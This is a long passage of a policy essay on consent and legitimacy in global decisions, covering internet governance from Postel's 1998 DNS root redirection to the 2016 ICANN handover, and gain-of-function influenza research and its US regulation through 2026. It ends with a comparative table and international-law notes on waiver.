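The IETF has no members, so it has no electorate. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list for free and comment on a draft. The chair then judges whether the group broadly agrees and has dealt with the objections. A single sound technical objection can hold up a popular draft, but one that the group has considered and rejected cannot. "Running code" means that engineers trust a design once separately written programs that implement it work together.

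This gives the chair a good deal of discretion, but nobody has to adopt the result. For example, the IETF published IPv6 in the 1990s to solve the address shortage, and roughly half of Google's users still connect without it.

### Postel's redirection of the root

Networks do not have this freedom with the root of the domain name system. A network can set up its own root, and a few groups have done so, but names that exist only in that root do not work for anyone who uses a different one.

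For years Postel ran the root largely on trust. His office, the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), worked under a Defense Department contract and decided what went into the root zone file. Network Solutions, a company under contract with the National Science Foundation, published the file from its server in Virginia, and the other root servers copied it. The company also had a monopoly on selling .com names, which had become very profitable.

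In late January 1998 Postel emailed eight of the 12 server operators and asked them to copy the file from his machine instead. They did so, although nobody had given him approval, according to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Remembering Jon Postel* (2012). Tech Monitor reported at the time that five servers moved. Users noticed nothing, because both machines held the same data. Postel began with the operators most likely to agree, according to *Jon Postel's papers*, a 2025 recollection on an internet history mailing list. An operator he asked later, possibly the Army's, told Network Solutions. Ira Magaziner, President Clinton's adviser on internet policy, then had an angry telephone call with Postel and the university's lawyers, and Postel reversed the change within days.

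Both men publicly called it a test. Magaziner said that IANA had been within its rights, but *History of unannounced changes to the DNS core* (2003) quotes Becky Burr, a Commerce Department official, complaining that Postel had acted without consultation. Crocker defends Postel in *anyone remember when the root servers were hi-jacked*, arguing that Network Solutions might have gone rogue and that somebody needed to check that the other servers could route around it. The French network engineer Stéphane Bortzmeyer sees the episode as a failed takeover that showed the American government was stronger than the "internet community".

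The two readings are compatible, since a technical test also shows who has control, and Postel ran his just before the government was due to publish its plan for the root. The operators followed him because they trusted him, but the government held the contracts and so prevailed. Neither Postel nor the government got this authority from the people whose names were in the file.

### ICANN and the World Summits

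The Commerce Department published its plan that week and a final policy in June 1998. It wanted a private non-profit body to take over, and promised to end American oversight by 30 September 2000. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) was founded in California in autumn 1998. Postel, who was to have been its chief technical officer, died that October.

The US Department of Commerce kept its role after the deadline passed. Its officials had to authorise every change ICANN wanted to make to the root zone, even an update to another country's record, before Verisign, which had bought Network Solutions, edited the file. In June 2005 the government announced that it would keep this role indefinitely. Two months later, after complaints from religious groups, it asked ICANN to delay .xxx, a new top-level domain for pornography sites. The request gave governments that already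 worried about American control an example of it.

Governments used the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, held in two parts, to object to US control of domain names. At the first part, in Geneva in 2003, they could not agree on how to govern the internet. Before the second, in Tunis in November 2005, China, Brazil and Iran pressed for an intergovernmental body. The European Union unexpectedly proposed a larger role for governments too, but the United States refused to give way.

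The Tunis compromise left control of ICANN and the root unchanged. It created the Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting open to everyone that can discuss any topic but cannot make decisions, and it promised "enhanced cooperation" between governments without defining the term. Two UN working groups later tried to define it but produced only controversial reports, according to *WSIS+20*, an article on the internet industry website CircleID.

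### The handover of 2016

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much of the world's internet traffic the agency was collecting. Controlling the root gives no access to anyone's messages, but the American claim to be a neutral steward of the root depended on trust. That October the heads of ICANN, the IETF and the other main technical bodies met in Montevideo and called for a faster end to the special American role. Brazil, whose president the agency had spied on, hosted a global meeting on internet governance the following April.

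On 14 March 2014, between those two events, the Commerce Department announced that it would hand over its role. It set these conditions for any plan:

1. The plan had to have broad support and strengthen the "multistakeholder" model, in which companies, engineers, civil society and governments decide together.
2. It had to keep the domain name system secure and stable.
3. It had to meet the needs of the organisations that rely on IANA's services.
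4. It had to keep the internet open.
5. It could not replace the American role with a government-led or intergovernmental body.

The users of IANA's services then wrote the plan in public over two years. Three groups, for names, addresses and protocols, each drafted a part, and a coordinating committee combined them. Another group worked out how to hold ICANN to account once Washington no longer could. ICANN delivered the result in March 2016, and the department approved it in June. Republicans in Congress, led by Senator Ted Cruz, argued that the plan would give Russia and China influence over free speech online. Four states sued to stop it, but a federal judge in Texas denied their request on 30 September, and the contract lapsed at midnight.

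An affiliate of ICANN now maintains the root, and the community can move the job to someone else if the affiliate performs badly. Five groups, one of them made up of governments, can together reject ICANN's budget or remove its entire board, and can enforce these powers in a California court. People with a complaint can go to an independent panel whose rulings bind ICANN, but some applicants for new domain endings have won such cases without getting the ending they wanted, according to *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation*, an opinion article on CircleID.

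This is the only case so far in which the state that held the power gave it up. The nuclear powers paid compensation or stopped testing, and the United States kept GPS. The drafting was open, so anyone interested could learn the facts, but the fifth condition limited their choices by ruling out the option many governments had requested since 2003. Washington decided who could take over its role, and the bodies that did so already agreed with it about how to run the internet.

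The handover seems to have made the arrangement more widely accepted, because it ended American authority over the root file, which had been the simplest argument for a UN takeover. The United States gave up little, since no administration had ever openly used that authority to remove another country's domain ending.

### Costs that adopters did not choose

Networks that adopted TCP/IP also got its weaknesses. Its designers built it for researchers who mostly trusted each other, and routers do not check whether a packet came from the address it carries. Networks also announce to each other which addresses they can reach, and for a long time operators accepted these announcements without checking them. In February 2008 Pakistan's telephone company tried to block YouTube at home and by mistake announced to the rest of the world that YouTube's traffic should go to Pakistan, which took the site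 down almost everywhere for about two hours. Engineers have since added checks, but a network that installs them pays for protection that partly benefits others, so many have been slow to do it.

Internet addresses were distributed unevenly from the beginning. IPv4, the version of the Internet Protocol that most networks adopted, has about 4.3 billion addresses. In the early years Postel's office and its successors gave blocks of 16.8 million each to organisations that asked, among them the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Ford. The Pentagon still holds more than 200 million, while the registry for Africa, which has about 1.5 billion people, has had roughly 120 million to distribute. The central pool ran out in February 2011, and latecomers must now buy addresses, share them among many users or move to IPv6. No rule discriminated against Africa, but those who arrived first got more,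 and nobody had asked the latecomers whether that was a fair way to divide a limited supply.

ICANN remained under American jurisdiction after the handover because it is still a California corporation. It needs licences from the US Treasury to deal with people in countries under sanctions. Victims of terrorism who had won judgments against Iran tried to seize its country domain, .ir, through the American courts. An appeals court refused in August 2016, partly because of the harm to others who used the domain. When Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's country domains in 2022, ICANN declined within days, saying its role was neutral. These outcomes are reassuring, but American judges made the decision that affected Iranian users.

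### The UN review of 2025 and what followed

The UN reviewed the results of the Tunis summit twenty years later, and the talks nearly failed. By 11 December 2025 most of the draft's 127 paragraphs were in dispute. The two ambassadors in charge, from Albania and Kenya, circulated a new version under the "silence procedure", by which a text passes if nobody objects before a deadline. The procedure nearly met Simmons's conditions for tacit consent, since every government knew what its silence would mean and could easily object. A handful objected, challenging 55 paragraphs, and the United States said it could not support the document. The president of the General Assembly produced a final compromise overnight, according to CircleID.

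In the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), governments agreed that internet governance must remain "global and multi-stakeholder in nature" and made the Internet Governance Forum permanent. The Assembly adopted the document without a vote on 17 December, though the United States expressed serious reservations about any standard that legitimises international governance of the internet (Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025)). China and the G77, a large group of developing countries, wanted a bigger role for governments.

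Each side then presented the WSIS+20 outcome text as supporting its position. A coalition of technical organisations welcomed it as a boost for the multistakeholder model, according to CADE's *Technical Community Coalition for Multistakeholderism welcomes WSIS+20 outcome on internet governance*. RCC, a regional body of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, said the text favoured a "multilateral approach", which usually means one that governments lead.

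The dispute moved to Doha, where the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, held its conference, which takes place every four years, from 9 to 27 November 2026. Shortly before it opened, a group of African countries proposed changing how the agency reviews its treaty on international telecommunications (CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*). Other proposals concerned the agency's role in domain name security and internet addresses. The agency did not explain in its closing announcement what became of them, and it has restricted the provisional texts to authorised users, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*.

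Oversight of the root servers has been unresolved since Postel's time. Nine of the 12 operators are American, three of them US government agencies, and no outside body can dismiss any of them. In February 2026 a working group of operators and ICANN participants agreed on a plan for a supervisory council with 24 votes, 12 for the operators and 12 for the organisations that run domain endings. In October the Internet Architecture Board (IAB) objected that the council could not hold the operators to account and would almost guarantee their future. Domain Brief's *Das IAB stellt sich gegen das geplante Aufsichtsmodell für die Root-Server* reports that the IAB wants seats for users, governments and engineers. ICANN's board was still considering the plan that month.

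### Who can attend

Critics of multistakeholder bodies argue that these bodies treat attendance as a public mandate. Meetings move around the world, the work is mostly in English, and regular participants tend to have employers who pay for their time. *The Multi-Stakeholder Mirage*, an opinion article on CircleID, complains that taking part confers authority that no public ever granted.

Governments accepted part of this criticism in the 2025 document, acknowledging that a lack of money and technical capacity, along with poor connections, keeps many developing countries from participating fully. Only 23% of people in low-income countries use the internet, against 94% in high-income ones, so many of the people with the least say are not yet online. In February 2026 African user groups asked ICANN to fund more places at its meetings. ICANN's chair replied at the end of August by listing existing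 programmes and made no new commitment (Domain Brief's *Afrikanische Nutzervertretung fordert Geld, der Vorstand antwortet mit einer Bestandsaufnahme*).

Defenders of the current system reply that government control through the UN would be more closed. Anyone with an internet connection can join an IETF mailing list, and online attendance now counts towards eligibility for the committee that selects the IETF's leaders. Diplomats excluded everyone else from the final UN talks in 2025, including the advisory board that the two ambassadors leading the talks had set up to represent outsiders. Governments may not speak for their people either, and some of those asking for more control regularly shut down the internet at home.

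The reply works well for protocols, because a network that had no part in writing a standard can ignore it. It is weaker for the root, where people who never attended a meeting must live with the result. Giving the operators half of the proposed council would make this problem worse, since the organisations it is meant to supervise would have the most votes.

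## Gain-of-function research on influenza and other viruses

Since 2011, scientists and governments have argued over experiments that could accidentally start a pandemic. Nobody can opt out of a pandemic the way a network can ignore an internet standard it dislikes.

*Gain-of-function research* gives an organism a new trait or strengthens an existing one. Much of it is routine and safe, such as engineering bacteria to make insulin. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist, and Thomas Inglesby, a health security specialist, have spent years criticising a small part of this research. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), they warn that the term "gain-of-function" is broad enough to mislead.

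That part concerns *potential pandemic pathogens*, which the US government defined in 2017 as pathogens that probably spread widely and uncontrollably among people and probably cause serious illness or death. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* reproduces the definition, under which such a pathogen is "enhanced" if it results from making a pathogen more transmissible or more virulent. Viruses that circulate in nature do not count as enhanced, however dangerous they are.

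Supporters of the work want to learn which genetic changes would make an animal virus dangerous to people, so that health officials can watch for those changes. Critics fear that an accident could release such a virus.

### Asilomar

Biologists had faced a similar choice in the 1970s over recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different species. After the voluntary halt of 1974, about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to match each laboratory's precautions to the estimated risk of its experiments, and to put off a few kinds of experiment. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned their agreement into guidelines for the laboratories it funded. Those guidelines still apply, although in August 2026 the agency proposed a replacement that would cover all biological hazards (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026).

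Nearly everyone at Asilomar was a molecular biologist. A few lawyers and some journalists attended, but nobody represented laboratory cleaners and technicians, the towns around the laboratories or the wider public. The organisers also left biological weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy praised the scientists for thinking about the consequences of their work, but complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the halt.

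The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did get a say in research done there. In 1976 its council halted the riskier recombinant DNA work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and appointed a board of residents that included a nurse, a nun and the owner of a heating oil business. The residents had the power to refuse, but they reached much the same conclusion as the scientists. In January 1977, after months of hearings, the board recommended that the work go ahead with some extra safeguards, and the city passed a law to that effect.

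The feared accidents never happened, and regulators relaxed the rules within a few years. People often cite Asilomar as proof that scientists can govern themselves. Its success depended partly on how few laboratories could do the work and on the participants stopping before they had made anything dangerous.

### The H5N1 papers of 2011

Influenza researchers stopped only after they had made more transmissible forms of H5N1, a bird flu. H5N1 seldom infects people, but by 2011 it had killed about 60% of those with confirmed infections. Teams under Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual animal stand-in for humans in flu research. Both teams wanted to identify markers for monitoring wild viruses, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function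 debates* (2021). NIH helped fund both projects. Safety officials had checked the laboratories, but nobody had asked the public or any international body whether the viruses should be made.

The teams sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, whose editors asked for a review by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a US government committee. It had 25 voting members, including microbiologists and law enforcement experts, and non-voting officials from 15 federal agencies (*Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*). In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would allow others to repeat the work. The teams had already made and stored the viruses, so the board could advise only on publication.

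In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause on research that could make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They defended their experiments as safe and important but acknowledged the "intense public debate" (*The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, 2025).

The World Health Organization then invited 22 people to Geneva in February, including the two lead researchers, representatives of their funders and the journals, and officials from countries that had supplied virus samples. The group wanted the pause to continue and favoured publishing both papers in full, partly because nobody had a workable way to give the missing details only to those who needed them. This was the first time anyone had consulted other governments about the work, and by then they could influence only what happened to the results.

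The American board met again at the end of March to consider the revised papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Fouchier had earlier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", but he now stressed that it spread less well than seasonal flu and had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. Michael Imperiale, a board member, complained that the original paper had led the board to believe otherwise. Another member, Michael Osterholm, objected that NIH had arranged the meeting to favour publication. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012. *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government had granted him an export licence.

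The pause ended up lasting a year, until the 39 signatories and one more declared it over in January 2013. Kennedy's complaint about Asilomar fits them better, because they chose what the pause covered and when it ended, and they were judging their own experiments. That May, a veterinary laboratory in Harbin, China, published a study of 127 hybrids of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic flu virus, a few of which spread through the air between guinea pigs.

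### The funding pause of 2014

Accidents in its own laboratories led the US government to intervene. In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) discovered that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax bacteria that colleagues had believed dead. The next month, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus.

In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for projects that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza viruses, or the deadly coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. Officials identified 18 projects that might qualify, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause was to last until the government had studied the risks and adopted a policy.

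### How likely is a laboratory pandemic?

In December 2014, Lipsitch and Inglesby published an example of the calculation they wanted the government to make. It concerns a laboratory at biosafety level 3, the second-highest containment level, working for one year on a deadly flu virus that spreads easily among people.

1. American laboratories working with dangerous pathogens reported four infections at this level in about 2,044 laboratory-years, which gives a risk of at least 0.2% a year.
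2. Models of flu outbreaks put the chance that one infected worker starts a global epidemic at between 5% and 60%. Multiplying the two figures gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.
3. Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's people, and the new virus might kill between 1% and 60% of those infected.
4. Multiplying the chance of a pandemic by its death toll gives 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year.

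An expected death toll is an average over all possible outcomes. In almost every year nobody would die, and in a very rare year many millions would. The article gives the lowest pandemic toll as 2 million. This looks like a mistake, because infecting 24% of 7 billion people at a 1% death rate would kill about 17 million, and only that number fits the final figure of 2,000 expected deaths.

A second set of records, from NIH's infectious disease laboratories, showed a higher risk. The laboratories had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker-year, which implies between 10,000 and more than 10 million expected deaths.

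Lipsitch and Inglesby listed reasons why their figures might be too high. Most such work takes place in laboratories with extra safeguards, a virus that spreads between ferrets might not spread between people, and one that did might kill fewer than 1% of the people it infected. They also listed reasons why the figures might be too low, such as weaker standards in some other countries.

Fouchier answered that the risk in his own laboratory was far smaller. Lipsitch and Inglesby examined his reasoning in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015).

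| Step | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of an infection per laboratory-year | At least 0.2% | Below 0.05% |
| Extra containment in his laboratory | No reduction | 10 times lower |
| Effect of vaccines and antiviral drugs on spread | No reduction | 100 times lower |
| Effect of quarantine on spread | No reduction | 100 times lower |

The two sides differ about fourfold on how often infections happen, and 100,000-fold on how much the safeguards help. With Fouchier's factors, the estimated chance of a pandemic falls to between one in 330 million and one in 4 billion per laboratory-year. He also took into account that vaccines could prevent the first infection, and concluded that his laboratory would have an infection less than once in a million years, according to a comment by the biosecurity analyst Lynn Klotz in NIH's *Combined Public Comments May 2015* (2015).

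Fouchier got his lower infection rate by counting only viruses, which had caused no reported infections in those 2,044 laboratory-years. But when an event has not happened in *N* years, the usual 95% upper limit on its yearly rate is 3/*N*, here about 0.15%, which is close to the figure he was disputing. The true limit is higher, because many of those years came from laboratories that did not work with viruses or used a different level of containment.

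The safeguard factors matter much more, and Fouchier had no data for the tenfold reduction or for the hundredfold effect of quarantine. They depend on an accident happening inside his laboratory, to a vaccinated worker, and on somebody noticing it. In all three accidents that the CDC had recently disclosed, staff had sent out dangerous material they thought was harmless, so the people at risk worked elsewhere. The SARS virus escaped in a similar way in Beijing in 2004, when a laboratory moved samples it had not fully inactivated. Nine people fell ill, and one died before officials contained the outbreak.

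Lipsitch and Inglesby thought that drugs and vaccines might make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious if someone noticed the infection in time. Even with the largest of those reductions and Fouchier's tenfold containment factor, their calculation gives about 20 to 24,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year. Klotz (2015) accepted Fouchier's infection rate and applied it to 30 laboratories, with a total 0.03% chance that an infection reaches the community. If such an infection has a 10% chance of causing a pandemic that kills 140 million people, the expected toll is 4,200 deaths. Fouchier's low risk estimate therefore depends on quarantine and drugs almost always working after an infection.

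His other argument was that ferret viruses may be less dangerous to people than critics assume. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that the case for the research rested on ferrets being a good guide to humans. If they are a poor guide, the experiments are both less dangerous and less valuable. Supporters can point out that CDC experts relied on markers from ferret studies to judge the threat from H7N9, another bird flu. Nobody knows whether this improved their decisions, because no one has ever identified a pandemic flu strain in advance.

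### Who may accept the risk

Even if everyone agreed on the probability of harm, they would still have to settle who is entitled to accept that risk for everyone else. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, drew on the Nuremberg Code, the rules for medical experiments that followed the trials of Nazi doctors. They argued that an experiment that endangers life is justified only if its humanitarian benefits outweigh the risk and safer methods cannot provide them. The ethical analysis *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) notes that the Code was written for research on human subjects, and that Lipsitch and his co-authors apply its reasoning to risky research in general.

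They did not apply the Code's first rule, which requires the subject's voluntary consent. No flu laboratory could get consent from everyone a pandemic might reach. A risk-benefit test is easier to meet, but it lets whoever applies it decide for everyone else.

### The 2017 framework

The government commissioned a risk study from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, which delivered more than 1,000 pages in December 2015. Accident records were too poor to give a reliable overall probability, so the firm mostly estimated how much riskier an altered virus would be than an ordinary one. This helped officials see which experiments added the most risk, but it could not settle the dispute with Fouchier. In May 2016 the advisory board concluded that only a small share of gain-of-function work needed extra oversight.

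The Department of Health and Human Services lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a new review. Agencies had to refer proposals likely to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen to a departmental committee, which weighed the risks and benefits before the agencies could fund them. The rules exempted vaccine development and surveillance. Each funding agency decided which proposals to refer, so the review's scope depended largely on how agencies interpreted the definition of such a pathogen.

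The committee met in private, and the department did not name its members or publish its reviews. The public learned from a press report in February 2019 that projects in Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories had been approved. Officials argued that the reviews contained confidential research plans. On 22 January 2020, the day before Wuhan went into lockdown, the critics Inglesby and Lipsitch published *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, which called for the government to publish its reviews before the work began, require senior officials to approve each experiment, and seek a common international approach.

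### The origin of Covid-19 and public trust

There are still two competing explanations for the Covid-19 pandemic. The first is that the virus passed from animals to people, probably through the wildlife trade. Many of the earliest known cases clustered around a Wuhan market that sold live wild mammals, and swabs from its stalls contained the virus alongside genetic material from raccoon dogs. Nobody has found an infected animal from there, because officials cleared the market before taking samples.

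The second possibility is a research accident. The Wuhan Institute of Virology collected bat coronaviruses and altered some of them, partly with American money. No public evidence shows that it had the pandemic virus, or a close enough ancestor, before the outbreak. China has not released the records that might show whether it did.

In a 2024 survey of 168 experts, the average respondent gave a 77% chance that Covid-19 had a natural origin and a 21% chance that it came from a research accident. A WHO expert group concluded in June 2025 that most of the available evidence favoured an animal source, but could not rule out a laboratory leak. American intelligence agencies are divided. The CIA shifted to favouring a research-related origin in January 2025, with low confidence. That April, the White House put up a web page presenting a laboratory leak as the true origin.

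The dispute over the virus's origin damaged trust, whatever the answer turns out to be. In February 2020 a group of scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning theories that the virus did not have a natural origin. The statement did not mention that its organiser, Peter Daszak, ran the organisation that had passed NIH money to the Wuhan institute. American officials denied for years that they had funded gain-of-function research there. In May 2024 NIH's deputy director, Lawrence Tabak, told Congress that the agency had funded such research in the generic sense of the term, though not in the sense that its rules covered. The altered viruses in that project were too distantly related to the pandemic virus to have become it, but the officials had used a narrow definition to answer a question that most people understood broadly.

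By 2023 about two thirds of Americans told pollsters that the COVID-19 virus had probably come from a laboratory. According to the Pew Research Center, the share with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in late 2023. Anger over lockdowns and vaccines explains part of that decline. Scientists could no longer review one another's work in private and expect the public to accept the result.

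### From the 2024 policy to the ban of 2026

In May 2024 the White House published a policy that covered more experiments than the 2017 framework but fewer than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists (Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies*). Lipsitch gave the policy an A minus but regretted that the public would still not get detailed information about the risky projects (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

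A US policy on oversight of this research was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and ordered a replacement policy within 120 days. Several experts supported tighter rules but thought the order's vague wording could stop useful, low-risk studies (Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health).

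The deadline for a new policy passed in early September 2025 without one. The American magazine Reason (2025) quoted Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH until the agency let him go that August, calling the delay "very disappointing". Officials had stopped research but had not yet explained which projects could resume.

The replacement finally appeared on 20 July 2026. The United States Government (2026), in its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dropped the old focus on pandemic pathogens and listed seven outcomes that could make work on any biological agent dangerous. They include making it more harmful or more transmissible, helping it to evade immunity or treatment, and recreating an extinct pathogen. Agencies may not fund research that seeks or achieves such an outcome, or carries a substantial risk of one, if it could seriously harm society.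 Research that only might lead there can go ahead after the following steps:

1. The lead scientist declares in writing that the proposal might qualify.
2. A committee of at least five experts at the scientist's institution helps to assess the risks and benefits, and to plan changes that keep the work outside the ban.
3. The funding agency sends the plan to a single independent review body, which should make a recommendation within 90 days.
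4. The agency decides whether to fund the work.

An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The review body must name its members and publish an annual report on its recommendations, so it should be less secretive than the 2017 committee. But the reports appear after the decisions, so they do not give the public the advance notice that Inglesby and Lipsitch wanted.

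The definition still leaves much to officials' judgement. Lipsitch, who has asked for stricter rules for over a decade, thinks they could apply the policy too permissively or too restrictively (SEJ, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy labels some research dangerous even though it already follows strict safety rules (ASM 2026). Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps to prevent illness (*Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

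Agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still showed NIH's guidance as pending. Research that officials flagged in 2025 must stay paused until the guidance and the review body are in place. This affects about 40 projects, roughly half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so the tuberculosis projects have little to do with the fear of a sudden pandemic that led to the order.

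### What one country's review can settle

A national government can decide what it pays for, inspect the laboratories on its territory and punish those who mislead it. It can also set conditions for some laboratories abroad by funding them, as the American government did in Rotterdam. The American government has not yet extended the ban to privately funded research, which would need a new law. It only "encourages global cessation" of research the ban does not cover.

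Other countries remain free to do the work, so the unilateralist's curse applies to governments' approvals too. A ban in one country may also move the research somewhere with weaker safeguards. This is a serious argument against a ban by one country alone, but an accident in a country that continues the research could still harm people.

No American review includes representatives from other countries. The 2026 policy encourages institutions to put local residents on their committees, much as Cambridge did, and allows the State Department to share information with the national review body. But a pandemic that began in Wisconsin would also kill people in countries such as Indonesia and Nigeria, which would probably have fewer vaccines and hospital beds. Asking every government for permission would probably end the research, including any that might help those countries. Notifying governments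 before funding the riskiest projects, publishing the assessments and answering objections would hinder the research far less. The parties to the London Protocol have already drafted a similar duty to consult for experiments at sea.

International law currently provides little control over this research. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits weapons but has no inspectors. The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which governments adopted in May 2025, includes a request that countries manage laboratory risks better but gives no one the power to license or stop an experiment. The United States left the WHO in January 2026.

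People harmed by a laboratory pandemic would also struggle to win compensation, which nuclear test victims obtained in part. When Missouri sued China over Covid-19, an American appeals court threw out the claims about how the virus had spread but allowed one claim, that China had hoarded masks and other protective equipment. In March 2025 a judge awarded the state $24 billion on that claim. China took no part in the case and rejects the judgment.

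## Why acceptance came in some cases and not in others

Governments wrote the freedom to orbit over other countries into a treaty within ten years of Sputnik. But scientists and governments still disagree about whether anyone should do work like that of the two laboratories that made H5N1 spread between ferrets fifteen years ago. Neither the Soviet Union nor the flu researchers sought international consent beforehand, so the lack of prior consent can't explain the difference.

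In the table, "accepted" means that most affected governments or users now rely on the result and few contest it. "Partly accepted" means that they accept one part and reject or work around another. "Refused" means that opponents stopped the action or made a repeat unlikely. "Late" means that the important facts came out only after the action or its preparations had begun.

| Action | Who was affected | Knew the facts? | Could refuse? | Who spoke for them? | Lasting say? | Method | Result |
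| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US tests in the Marshall Islands | Islanders | Partly | No | Their government | No | Payment with a release | Still disputed |
| US, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere | Everyone | Partly | No | Governments | Unequal | Treaty for the future | Partly accepted |
| French tests in the Pacific | Neighbouring countries | Partly | No | Australia, New Zealand | No | Promise to stop | Partly accepted |
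| Nevada tests | Americans downwind | Late | Only the payment | Congress | Through elections | Payment with a release | Partly accepted |
| French tests, as seen by victims | Polynesians, Algerians | Late | Only the payment | Members of parliament | Polynesians only | Payment with a release | Still disputed |
| LOHAFEX iron trial | Users of the Southern Ocean | Yes | No | German ministries | No | Expert review after a halt | Still disputed |
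| Haida Gwaii iron release | North Pacific fishing communities | No | No | Haida Nation, Canada | No | Village vote | Refused |
| SPICE and SCoPEx balloon tests | People near the sites | Late | Yes | Campaigners, Saami Council | No | Expert review | Refused |
| Make Sunsets balloons | Everyone, very slightly | Late | Only by a national ban | Mexican government | No | None | Still disputed |
| Alameda salt spray | City residents | Late | Yes | City council | Over the site | Approval sought late | Refused |
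| Sputnik's overflight | All countries | Partly | No | Governments at the UN | Consultation only | Acquiescence | Accepted |
| West Ford needles | Astronomers | Partly | No | Their international union | Consultation only | Expert review | Partly accepted |
| GPS | Users worldwide | Mostly | At first | ICAO, European Union | Europe only | Adoption by use | Partly accepted |
| TCP/IP | Networks and their users | Yes | At first | Engineers | Yes | Adoption by use | Accepted |
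| Control of the domain name root | Everyone online | Yes | No | Governments, engineers | Partly, since 2016 | Transfer of control | Partly accepted |
| Recombinant DNA | Laboratory staff, the public | Partly | Only in Cambridge | Biologists | Only in Cambridge | Expert review after a moratorium | Accepted |
| H5N1 experiments | Everyone | Late | No | Scientists, a US board | No | Expert review after a moratorium | Still disputed |

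### What the methods can settle

In international law, a state that consents before or during an act makes it lawful towards itself, but a state that agrees afterwards only waives its right to complain. For example, a state can consent in advance to a foreign aircraft crossing its territory. A speaker at the United Nations commission that codifies international law explained that a waiver removes neither the wrongfulness of the act nor the responsibility for it. Chwang quotes Van De Veer's objection that it is "surpassingly mysterious" how later consent could give up an earlier right. A waiver avoids this problem because it ends the claim without changing whether the act was wrongful.

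Actors in these cases relied on seven main methods:

- *Acquiescence* can settle the past, because a silent state may lose its claim, and the future, because the practice may become law. Alfaro, in *Separate Opinion of Vice-President Alfaro*, written as a judge of the International Court of Justice, called passiveness its most general form.
- *Adoption by use* bears only on the future, and it loses force once users can no longer stop.
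- A *binding promise to stop*, such as France's, settles only the future.
- A *treaty for the future* sets rules for later actions and leaves earlier ones alone.
- *Payment with a release of claims* settles the past but does not regulate the next action.
- *Expert review after a moratorium* means that scientists or officials halt the work and then decide which parts may resume. It settles only the future, since the viruses or data already exist.
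- *Transfer of control* means that the actor hands its authority to a body it does not run. It changes who decides from then on.

Courts do not readily infer a waiver. Before Nauru became independent in 1968, its leaders signed an agreement on the future of the island's phosphate industry. Australia, which had administered the island, later argued that by signing they had given up their claim to have the mined land restored. The International Court of Justice rejected this argument in 1992 because the agreement did not mention the claim and the Nauruans had not clearly waived it in any other way. The Marshallese agreement also came with self-government, but it expressly settled every claim, so the islanders could not argue that it left theirs out. They could still argue that the release was invalid, since a state's waiver may fail if the other side caused a serious mistake about the facts.

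Because France promised to stop its atmospheric tests, Australia did not get a ruling on the tests already carried out. The ICJ's *Nuclear Tests Case (Australia v. France)* (1974) notes that the interim order against the tests lapsed with the judgment, leaving Australia with only the promise. In their *Joint Dissenting Opinion*, Onyeama, Dillard and colleagues complained that the Court had told Australia to argue jurisdiction and admissibility and then addressed neither. Just Security, a law and policy website, distinguishes reparation for harm from guarantees that it will not happen again. The French promise and the 1963 treaty offered guarantees without reparation.

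### Four explanations

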